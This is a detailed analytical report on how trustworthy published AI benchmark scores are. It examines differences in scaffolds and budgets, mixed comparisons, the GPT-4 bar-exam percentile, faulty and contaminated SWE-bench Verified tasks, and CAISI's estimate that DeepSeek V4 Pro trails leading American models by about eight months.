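Safeguards can lower a capability score, probably only slightly for ordinary software repairs but more for questions about hacking or dangerous biology. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that lacked the developers' external filters but still had the refusals trained into the models.

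Scores also depend on the service that runs the model. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different companies and found that some services cut answers short or returned errors, which it counted as failures for this experiment. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 points between its own connection and a more common one. Faults like these nearly always lower an outsider's score. When an independent result is lower than a developer's, the developer may have inflated its number, or the outsider may not have gotten the model's best performance.

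CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Matching those scores, which were for science and mathematics questions, can rule out serious errors in how CAISI ran the model, but it is weak evidence about whether the scaffold suits the model on long software tasks.

### When a chart compares models tested differently

The same differences cause more trouble when someone compares two models. Anthropic ran its own tests on Mythos but took competitors' scores from their developers' documents or from public leaderboards, as it discloses below the main table of results. *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), from the trade publication R&D World, turned that table into the headline "Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons" and warned readers that nobody had independently verified the figures. Even if every figure were verified,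 the comparison could still be unfair, because the developers may have used different set-ups.

Two comparisons on SWE-bench Pro rank GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opposite orders, though both use accurate numbers. Anthropic's table shows GPT-5.4 ahead by 57.7% to 53.4%. When CAIS ran both models in its plain scaffold, Opus 4.6 led by 56.7% to 50.5%.

Anthropic marks the Terminal-Bench comparison with GPT-5.4 as inexact because OpenAI used a specialised scaffold. Readers can calculate Mythos's lead in three ways from the figures in the system card.

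| How the scores were obtained | Mythos | GPT-5.4 | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own figure | 82% | 75.1% | 6.9 |
| Anthropic ran both, standard limits | 82% | 68.3% | 13.7 |
| Anthropic ran both, longer limits and corrected tasks | 92.1% | 75.3% | 16.8 |

Copying OpenAI's figure made Mythos's lead look smaller, so a mixed comparison does not always favor the company that publishes it. Anthropic couldn't produce a matching score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It struggled to reproduce earlier results for that model, including its own from February, which had matched the published score.

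An analyst who mixes official and company scores can make a false comparison. In CAISI's tests on SWE-bench Verified, Mythos scored 89.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, a lead of 2.5 points for Mythos. Comparing Anthropic's 93.9% for Mythos with CAISI's 87.1% for Opus 4.8 would give a lead of 6.8 points.

Rankings of open models have the same problem. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In eight reports, the developers reran all the rival models under one set-up. In 22, they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. The other ten did not make clear where those scores came from. In most of the 22, developers reran some rivals and copied the scores of others, so even the rivals' scores were not comparable with one another.

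These counts are approximate. Two AI models classified the reports, a third settled their disagreements and a program checked that the quoted passages existed, but no person had checked the classifications. The first two models gave the same answer for about 85% of reports on whether developers had rerun rivals' models, and for 82% on whether they had copied scores. The sample excludes models whose documentation links to no paper, so it may make reporting practices look better than they are.

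Developers sometimes have to copy a rival model's score because they cannot run the model themselves. Even when they can, testing it in a scaffold designed for their own model may understate what the rival can do. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the best available product for finding the limits of what AI can do, but warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside testers report both kinds of score.

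The same mismatch can affect comparisons over time, even within one company. According to the post, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the tool and turned off extended reasoning, which it turned on again for Opus 4.6. The writer concludes that few of Anthropic's scores are comparable with one another, but this overstates the effect of some of the changes. Averaging 25 runs instead of five, for example, makes a score more precise without tending to raise or lower it, whereas adding tools or reasoning can change what the model can do.

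CAISI gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos the same budget and scaffold, so its results allow a rough check on the most recent jump in scores. Mythos scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.6 in CAISI's tests and 13 points higher in Anthropic's. Most of the improvement Anthropic reported therefore also appears in a set-up Anthropic did not choose.

### What a model can do and what users get

The right settings depend on the question. A legislator who wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid needs to know what it can do at its best, because attackers may spend heavily on computing, build better tools and find ways around safeguards. That calls for a test at maximum effort with safeguards off. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure on a small budget might only mean that the budget was too small.

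Even a score at maximum reasoning effort may not show a model's full ability. Mythos scored 82% on Terminal-Bench when Anthropic ran it at that setting, but the time limit still constrained it. It reached 92.1% with more time and corrected tasks.

An agency that wants to buy an AI system for its staff needs a test of the public version, at the default effort setting and with the usual safeguards, on tasks like those its staff do. A score that depends on four-hour attempts may be irrelevant if staff will wait only a few minutes or if the agency can't afford the computing.

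CAISI used both approaches in one report. It turned the developers' filters off to measure "maximal capabilities", because with them on it might have mistaken a refusal for a lack of skill. It then tested the safeguards of publicly available models as the public would encounter them, since removing the filters would have made those products look less safe than they were.

Company announcements sometimes mix the question of what a model could do with the question of what customers get. According to a footnote in the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, all scores use each model's highest available effort unless otherwise noted, which suits the first question. But the scores for three Claude models have safeguards on, which suits the second. The footnote also notes that each company's scores on one cybersecurity test come from different tasks. A policy analyst who copied that test's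 row into a briefing without the footnote would wrongly imply that the tasks were the same, even if they copied every number correctly.

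## What happened when cited results were checked?

Few published scores get a second measurement like the one CAISI made of Mythos. When people have checked the kinds of scores policymakers cite, the numbers have often held up. Problems have more often involved the test, the model version, or the group of people the developer compared the model with.

### How rarely anyone checks

The broadest evidence comes from *Evaluation Cards*, a project that proposes a standard format for test results. Its researchers applied the format to about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from public leaderboards, standard testing software and volunteers' contributions. The researchers merged entries that gave the same model different names, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". They recorded who reported each result, which settings they included, and whether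 results from different sources matched.

| Finding | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|
| 98.2% had a single source | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
| 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun | 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring measure |
| 51.9% contained scores that differed by more than 5% | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same measure |

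The first finding means that a reader could cross-check only about 900 pairs. The other 98.2% had a single source, but that source could be an outsider, such as a public leaderboard, rather than the developer. Results that came only from the developer were most common on tests of AI agents, at 15.1%, and rare on safety tests, at 0.8%. But agent tests matter more in policy debates than a reader might infer from that percentage. Meserole, for example, cited one of them, SWE-bench Verified, to Congress.

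To decide whether someone could rerun a test, the researchers looked for two basic settings, the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers) and the maximum length of those answers. The length limit was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, they also looked for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and any limits on the run. No agent result included the evaluation plan or the run limits. For 180 pairs reported by both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

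A figure of zero probably understates what developers disclose. The collection was built largely from leaderboards and software records, so it may miss details that a company explains in prose. Anthropic's system card for Mythos, for example, gives the number of runs and the reasoning effort. But the researchers' short list left out computer hardware, among other things, so even a complete entry might not be enough to reproduce a score.

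The 51.9% figure is the easiest of the three to misuse because it represents 94 of only 181 groups, a tiny part of the collection. Among all the pairs with more than one source, only 7.2% crossed the 5% threshold. The researchers also applied the same threshold to every test, regardless of length. If 5% means five percentage points, a model whose true score is 75% could get scores that far apart on two runs of a 198-question test up to a quarter of the time by chance alone. The researchers found that disagreement was common in the few cases where they could compare organisations directly, but they did not find that half of all AI scores are wrong.

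The benchmarks themselves came with little explanation. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information on the researchers' 28-item list, or about three items.

### GPT-4 and the top 10% of the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulation of the bar exam, the test US law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, from Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers who ran the simulation, also put the model in the 90th percentile.

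Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish percentiles. OpenAI explained how it had calculated GPT-4's percentiles on other exams, but gave no source for this one. The closest thing to a source that Martínez found was a footnote in an early draft of a paper by the people who ran the simulated bar exam. They had looked up GPT-4's score in a chart from "a recent exam administration" and found that it approached the 90th percentile.

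A chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 298. But February is a poor month for comparing GPT-4 with other candidates, because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took it in Illinois were repeating it. The middle score is about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 scored about 34 points above the typical February candidate but only about 16 above the typical July one.

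Martínez recalculated the percentile for three other groups.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who takes the July exam | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last group, the paper's table gives the 45th percentile for the whole exam, but its abstract gives about the 48th.

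For first-timers, Martínez used official averages and assumed that scores follow a bell curve. To compare GPT-4 with those who passed, he removed everyone below the pass mark. If the model beats a share *b* of all first-timers, and a share *f* of them fail, then:

share of passers that the model beats = (*b* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If 30% of first-timers fail, a model that beats 62% of first-timers beats (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 46% of those who passed. GPT-4's score is the same in every row of the table, and its percentile falls only because it is compared with stronger test-takers.

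The right row depends on the claim. OpenAI wrote about "test takers", so the July group, which puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile, is a reasonable choice. The last row is the right one for comparing GPT-4 with qualified lawyers. Even that row is a generous measure of legal skill, since the exam doesn't test the law of any particular state and lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work.

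Martínez also tested the score itself and reproduced GPT-4's reported 158 on the 200 multiple-choice questions, which carry half the marks. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, but worked examples with step-by-step reasoning significantly improved results over a basic prompt. He had more doubts about the essay score of 140 because of how the original team had graded the answers. If the graders were too generous, the percentiles in the table are also too high.

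OpenAI's other test results gave readers reason to doubt the bar exam claim in 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher than its predecessor on the bar exam, but only 40 points higher on the law school admissions test and no higher on the writing section of a graduate admissions test. GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam in English literature, which American high-school students take. Essays make up half the bar exam, so a model that was weak on other writing tests was unlikely to score in the top 10%.

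The researchers who ran the simulation rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. OpenAI itself does not seem to have replied.

### What officials repeated about GPT-4

It is hard to find a hearing statement or government report that repeats the "top 10%" figure, but officials and witnesses did repeat the weaker claim that AI had passed the bar exam. In *Testimony to U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property*, four months after GPT-4's launch, Sag (2023) said that large language models "can pass the bar exam". Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee also mentioned GPT-4's success in their papers on frontier AI. Martínez's re-evaluation still supports that claim. It estimates that GPT-4 scored higher than about 68% of July candidates, which is far above the pass mark, since 68% of candidates in Illinois passed in July 2023.

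Other official publications made similar comparisons between AI and people, with similar gaps. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) states, without citing a source, that ChatGPT could pass the AP exams in statistics and biology with scores above the 80th percentile. The figures probably came from OpenAI's launch results, where these were two of the model's better subjects. Its weaker result in English literature would give readers a different impression.

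The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, reports that GPT-4 "scored around the median human level" on calculus questions. It does not identify the exam or the people GPT-4 was compared with. Most adults could not answer calculus questions, so the comparison was presumably with people who had studied the subject. Nobody seems to have shown that either publication is wrong, but both omit who else took the test, the same detail that caused the trouble with the bar exam.

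Avoiding developers' claims can also mislead readers. The Congressional Research Service's August 2023 overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, relied on Stanford's AI Index to describe technical progress. It quoted the index's finding that "year-over-year improvement on many benchmarks continues to be marginal", although it also quoted a passage praising the abilities of the newest large models. The index had come out in April, only weeks after GPT-4, so a member of Congress who read the first quotation in August could easily have underestimated how fast AI was improving.

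None of these results, including the 90th and 68th percentile figures, describes a current model, and GPT-4 is now more than three years old.

### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tasks

The bar exam was a sound test, but the comparison was poor. SWE-bench Verified is a weaker test because many of its tasks are faulty, although testers can reproduce its scores fairly well.

When OpenAI gave up the benchmark in February 2026, it published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, had serious problems:

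- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the description never mentioned. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair failed if the programmer had chosen another name.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics program, but the tests covered three.
- The other seven tasks had a mixture of problems.

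The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI chose to audit. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. The 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may include more faulty ones, though probably at a lower rate, because o3 could solve those tasks consistently.

Very high scores look odd given these numbers. OpenAI described the 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Mythos solved about 469 in Anthropic's tests, so at least 51 of those must have been among the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. CAISI left out 11 tasks and measured a lower score of 89.6%. Even if all 11 were among the 82, Mythos must have solved at least 20 of the remaining 71.

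A stronger model might solve a faulty task by guessing a missing function name from the style of the surrounding code, and the reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. But a model could also solve a faulty task because it had seen the answer. OpenAI found signs of this in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from a later version of the software.

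OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it gave another model, GPT-5, the description, the human repair and the tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw out details the target model could know only from training. One AI judge rated how much the target revealed, and a second checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. People then reviewed the examples OpenAI published. Gemini reproduced details of the problem and the repair when given only a task's ID number. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

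The experiment shows that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI concluded that higher scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the test and no longer reflect meaningful improvement in programming. That claim is stronger than the experiment can support, although the 31 nearly impossible tasks are further evidence for it.

A private test is a more useful check for contamination than an independent rerun, which can't settle the question because a contaminated model will reproduce its memorized answers in the rerun too. In April 2026, CAISI ran several models on both SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, its own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

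| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The three models are within eight points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but up to 37 points apart on PortBench, which is private. Contamination could explain the difference, but the two tests also involve different work, and PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weak ones. Whatever the reason, someone who looked only at SWE-bench Verified would think GPT-5.4 mini was much closer to GPT-5.5 than it is on PortBench.

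### Why the benchmark stayed in use

OpenAI urged other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores as well. Anthropic still published one for Mythos in April, and Meserole cited it to a House subcommittee in June. CAISI also kept the benchmark in its April evaluation, where it counted for no more than a tenth of each model's overall rating. CAISI described only two of its nine benchmarks as held-out and uncontaminated, and SWE-bench Verified was not one of them.

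Two reasonable arguments for keeping an old test are that it allows comparisons with earlier models and that its faulty tasks affect every model that takes it. CAISI limited the effect of those tasks by combining the test with eight others. Meserole's argument that progress was on trend relied much more on this one test.

Nothing suggests that Meserole has amended his statement. The 93% figure needs no correction, since Anthropic reported roughly that score, but the subcommittee needed a warning that the company that created the Verified version no longer trusted it.

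OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it ran the same contamination check on that test, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. But SWE-bench Pro also has many broken tasks, so neither test now reliably measures how well the best models program.

### Scores for another version or another budget

A score can also be accurate but obtained with a model or budget that users will never have. Meta's LMArena score for the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest example.

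The same question applies to any score from a launch announcement, including the o3 results that California Assembly staff cited. Before repeating the staff's claim today, an analyst would need to confirm that OpenAI's customers received the version the company had tested, with similar computing power.

The budget can matter as much as the version. OpenAI's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles came from an expensive run, so it is good evidence of what a model can do when spending is not limited, but poor evidence of what a government office would get from an ordinary subscription. CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 63% on the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, but those scores are not comparable with scores on the first version.

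Changing the scaffold can have a similar effect. CAIS found that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in Codex than in a plain scaffold. A tester who used only the plain scaffold might accuse OpenAI of exaggerating, even though the tester and OpenAI had tested different products.

### Scores that held up

Some checks have confirmed developers' scores. Before CAISI ran its own set of benchmarks on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reran GPQA Diamond with DeepSeek's recommended settings. The model scored 90%, and CAISI reported that it had reproduced the developer's result. CAISI did this mainly to check that it had set the model up correctly, but the rerun also shows that DeepSeek's published score was sound.

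The check can't show that the reported score was exact. At 90%, the standard error on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 2.1 points, so a small exaggeration would be hard to detect. Epoch AI's comparison of eight models on this test has the same limitation. Scores on GPQA Diamond are also close to the maximum. GPT-5.5 scored 96% in CAISI's test, which leaves only about eight wrong answers, so further gains will be weak evidence about a model's knowledge of science.

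CAIS found a closer match on a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic reported 51.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and CAIS measured 51.4%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 731. The agreement is impressive because CAIS used its own plain scaffold. It also makes it less likely that Anthropic deliberately exaggerated, at least for this score. But both organisations ran the same public tasks, so the tasks themselves could still be faulty.

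GPQA Diamond and the multiple-choice half of the bar exam both have an answer key and need no scaffold, so two testers have fewer ways to get different results. Agent tests leave much more room for disagreement, so the Opus 4.5 result is more surprising than the other successes.

Clear failures to reproduce a score are harder to find than public debate about AI benchmarks might suggest. The closest example is GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, which CAIS scored three points below OpenAI's result even when running the model in Codex. Random variation between runs could explain a gap of this size, as could a difference in settings that OpenAI did not describe.

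There may be more failures than have been found. Outsiders can't rerun a test on an unreleased model and have little reason to rerun one on a model nobody uses any more. The checks therefore mostly cover popular models and public tests, where a developer would be most likely to be caught.

### What a correction would have to change

An official who learns of a problem with a cited score needs to know what kind it is, because each kind requires a different correction.

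| Result of the check | Example | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|
| The score holds | Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro | None |
| The score does not reproduce | No clear case, though GPT-5.4 scored lower on SWE-bench Pro | Give both scores and the settings |
| The score belongs to another version or budget | Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | Name the version and the budget |
| The test is faulty | SWE-bench Verified | Add a warning, or use a better test |
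| The human comparison is faulty | GPT-4 on the bar exam | Name the comparison group, or drop the percentile |

Only a failure to reproduce a result casts doubt on the number itself. In the last three rows, the figures in a committee report would match those in the system card, so a fact-checker who compared the two might approve a misleading sentence.

Corrections are also easy to miss. A witness who quoted a company accurately has little reason to revise the statement when someone later finds a fault in the test, and anyone who reads the statement years afterwards will see only the original claim. Government web pages are easier to change. CAISI updated its DeepSeek evaluation the day after releasing it, and the UK government's discussion paper has a 2025 update but still includes the calculus comparison.

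The page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by 100 experts, carries a notice that the government has withdrawn the publication. This official label can mislead readers, because the notice appeared when the report moved to another website and has nothing to do with errors.

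## How far behind are Chinese models, and why do the answers differ?

In 2025 and 2026, estimates of how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones ranged from about a month to a year. The estimates differ mainly because people compared different models, counted time from different dates and used different tests. In May 2026, CAISI published the most detailed estimate, which placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Most of that gap comes from three of CAISI's nine tests.

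### DeepSeek's claim of parity

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) advertised "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1", another reasoning model.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the company compared R1 with a version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, so parity would have meant a lag of about five weeks. Of the ten benchmarks with scores for both models, R1 led on five and o1 on five.

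R1 never led by more than 2.5 percentage points. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, it scored 79.8% to the OpenAI model's 79.2%, a difference of less than a fifth of one question. OpenAI's model had some larger leads, including 4 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. "On par" was therefore fair for mathematics and competitive programming, but it overstated R1's knowledge.

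For this comparison, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tested R1 themselves but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. They also warned that benchmarks released before 2024 might be contaminated, meaning that R1 might have been trained on some of the test questions. They had removed training texts that shared ten consecutive words with a question or its solution, but this filter cannot catch paraphrases.

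### How Congress's researchers and investigators put it

The Congressional Research Service's two-page briefing *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025) handled DeepSeek's numbers carefully. It told legislators that V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, had scored about as well as leading American models "according to the company's reporting", and it used similar wording for DeepSeek's training methods, chips and costs. For R1, it listed the kinds of test that DeepSeek had used but gave no scores.

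The Congressional Research Service briefing attributes the results to DeepSeek but does not compare them with any outside result, so readers cannot tell from it whether they are right. It also does not estimate how far behind the company was.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened its April 2025 report on DeepSeek with a remark from an unnamed "U.S. AI Executive", who dismissed claims of an 18-month American lead and said "it's closer to three months". The remark includes no model, test or date, so nobody can check it. Readers also can't tell what the executive's company stood to gain, since a narrow lead could be used to argue for restrictions on Chinese rivals or for lighter rules at home.

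The two bodies also differed over where R1's abilities came from. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. After meeting American industry leaders, the committee concluded that this was "highly likely". The Congressional Research Service presented the accusation as OpenAI's claim and added that other experts thought it would be hard to prove.

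### Six months or eight?

Three witnesses gave Congress longer estimates than the executive's. Two spoke at a House science subcommittee hearing on 8 April 2025. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a non-profit that studies innovation policy, put DeepSeek "about eight months behind the state of the art" (Fist 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compared the company's January models to the best American ones of summer 2024 (Allen 2025, *DeepSeek*). In June, Clark told the Select Committee that R1 and its May update had each been about six months behind when they came out.

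| Source | Lag | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | About five weeks, if R1 equalled o1 | Its own tests of R1 and OpenAI's published scores for o1 |
| Unnamed executive, April 2025 | About three months | Not stated |
| Allen, April 2025 | Roughly five to seven months | Not stated for this comparison |
| Fist, April 2025 | About eight months | A public leaderboard and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive |
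| Clark, June 2025 | About six months | Anthropic's private tests |

Fist explained in a note to his figure that V3 performed about as well on benchmarks as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. He cited LLM-Stats, a website that ranks models, and an essay about DeepSeek and export controls by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Part of the Institute for Progress's evidence came from a company that competes with DeepSeek and wanted strict controls, though the institute itself doesn't sell AI models.

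Clark made a very similar comparison. He judged the original R1 to be about as good as the same Claude model, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. Much of the difference between six months and eight could therefore come from the choice of dates.

| Starting point | End point | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet finishes training | V3 finishes training | About 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, June 2024 | R1's release, January 2025 | 7 months |
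| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, June 2024 | V3's release, December 2024 | 6 months |
| Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, October 2024 | V3's release, December 2024 | 2 months |

The last row shows that one model name can refer to different versions. Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 under the same name, and DeepSeek compared V3 with that version. V3 beat it easily in mathematics but trailed by 6 points on GPQA Diamond and 9 on SWE-bench Verified. Someone who considered the two models equal overall could report a lag of two months, and "V3 matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet" would describe that comparison as well as it describes Fist's.

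### A rival's private tests

Anthropic's results for R1 are independent in the narrow sense that Anthropic did not make the model. But Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, chose the tests and supplied the Claude scores that R1's were compared with.

Clark told the committee that the updated R1 succeeded about 20% less often than Claude Sonnet 4 on ten hard hacking challenges, and that an Anthropic model from October 2024 beat the updated R1 on six of the ten. He also said the update raised R1's score from about 17 to 22 out of 100 on a set of tests about designing and acquiring dangerous pathogens. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, scored about 50 on those tests, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80.

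Clark also reported that R1 did better than Anthropic's newest models on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons. That makes it less likely that Anthropic picked only the results that suited it, although he says the six-month figure comes from "some of the evaluations" the company uses.

Clark argued that tests of this kind should stay private so that developers cannot tune their models to them. The updated R1 had looked close to the best American models on public tests, but not on Anthropic's. This is a good argument for private benchmarks, but because the tests were private, the committee had to trust Anthropic. As a remedy, Clark proposed that the government design and run such tests itself, through CAISI and other bodies.

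A former State Department official, writing in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* in August 2026, recalled that the government's CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release. According to the official, the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because leaders at the Department of Commerce could not decide what to do with them. In April 2025, Fist told Congress that Washington's first reaction to DeepSeek had relied only on the company's own analysis. If the official is right, a government measurement existed by then, but legislators did not have it, which left the same kind of gap in the evidence as when a company withholds a result.

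NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

### What CAISI found when it tested V4

CAISI's next major evaluation of DeepSeek covered V4 Pro. Here the developer's tests and the government's can be set side by side.

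In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that V4 scored nearly as high as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 90.1% against 91.3% on GPQA Diamond and 80.6% against 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI concluded that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But on CAISI's own tests, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

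CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, which suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". It also acknowledged that V4 trailed the leading American models as an agent. At least for reasoning, DeepSeek's own estimate is therefore closer to CAISI's eight months than the two-month figure is.

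| CAISI's test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience, harder science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
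| OTIS-AIME-2025, mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 nearly tied with Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and beat it on FrontierScience and all three mathematics competitions. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI regards PortBench and the part of ARC-AGI-2 it used as held-out and uncontaminated.

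These three tests strongly affect the overall result because CAISI weights five subjects equally: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test in the table, so it counts as much as the three mathematics competitions together. In a rough average using CAISI's weights, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 7.7 percentage points across the nine tests. The gap falls to 4.0 points without the two held-out tests, and to 0.6 points without the hacking test as well.

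Contamination could explain both this pattern and the PortBench results described earlier. But DeepSeek may also have trained V4 better for science and mathematics than for long hacking or programming tasks.

The two sides got different gaps on the same test, so the choice of tests doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 0.2 points in DeepSeek's table and by 5 in CAISI's. DeepSeek ran V4 in its own scaffold, with up to 500 steps per task. CAISI ran both models with the general-purpose scaffold and token budget described earlier, and V4 scored nearly 7 points lower than in DeepSeek's run.

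### How CAISI turns scores into months

To combine its tests, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model solves the task half the time. An easier task or a more able model raises the chance of success towards 100%.

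Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty, δ, cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference in their abilities.

CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. V4 scores 800 and Opus 4.6 scores 999, a difference of 199 points. On the usual Elo scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so:

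ratio of odds = 10^(199/400) = 3.1

CAISI rounds the increase in a model's odds of solving a task to threefold for every 200 points. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6's odds are then 3.1 to 1, so it solves the task 3.1 / 4.1 = 76% of the time.

The same difference in ability looks smaller on very easy or very hard tasks.

| V4's chance of solving a task | Opus 4.6's chance |
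|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 97% |

This is one reason why saturated tests show little about who is ahead. GPT-5.5, the best model in the evaluation, scored 1,260, which is 460 points above V4. Its odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times V4's, so it would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

CAISI estimates the lag in months by plotting the ability of leading American and Chinese models against their release dates, fitting a line for each country and measuring the time between the lines at the same level of ability. V4 matches GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. CAISI gives a 95% margin of 28 points either way for V4's ability. If American models took about six months to get from V4's level to Opus 4.6's, they gained roughly 33 points a month, so the margin equals a little under a month either way. It does not include the uncertainty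 from the choice of tests, which is much larger.

The formula also gives each model a single number for ability, so it can't represent a model that is ahead in one subject and behind in another. V4, for example, did better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and much worse at hacking. "Eight months behind" is an average across subjects, and V4's lag in any one of them could be longer or shorter. CAISI says it chose this version of the formula because it is simple and predicts results well.

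### Reasons to doubt CAISI's estimate

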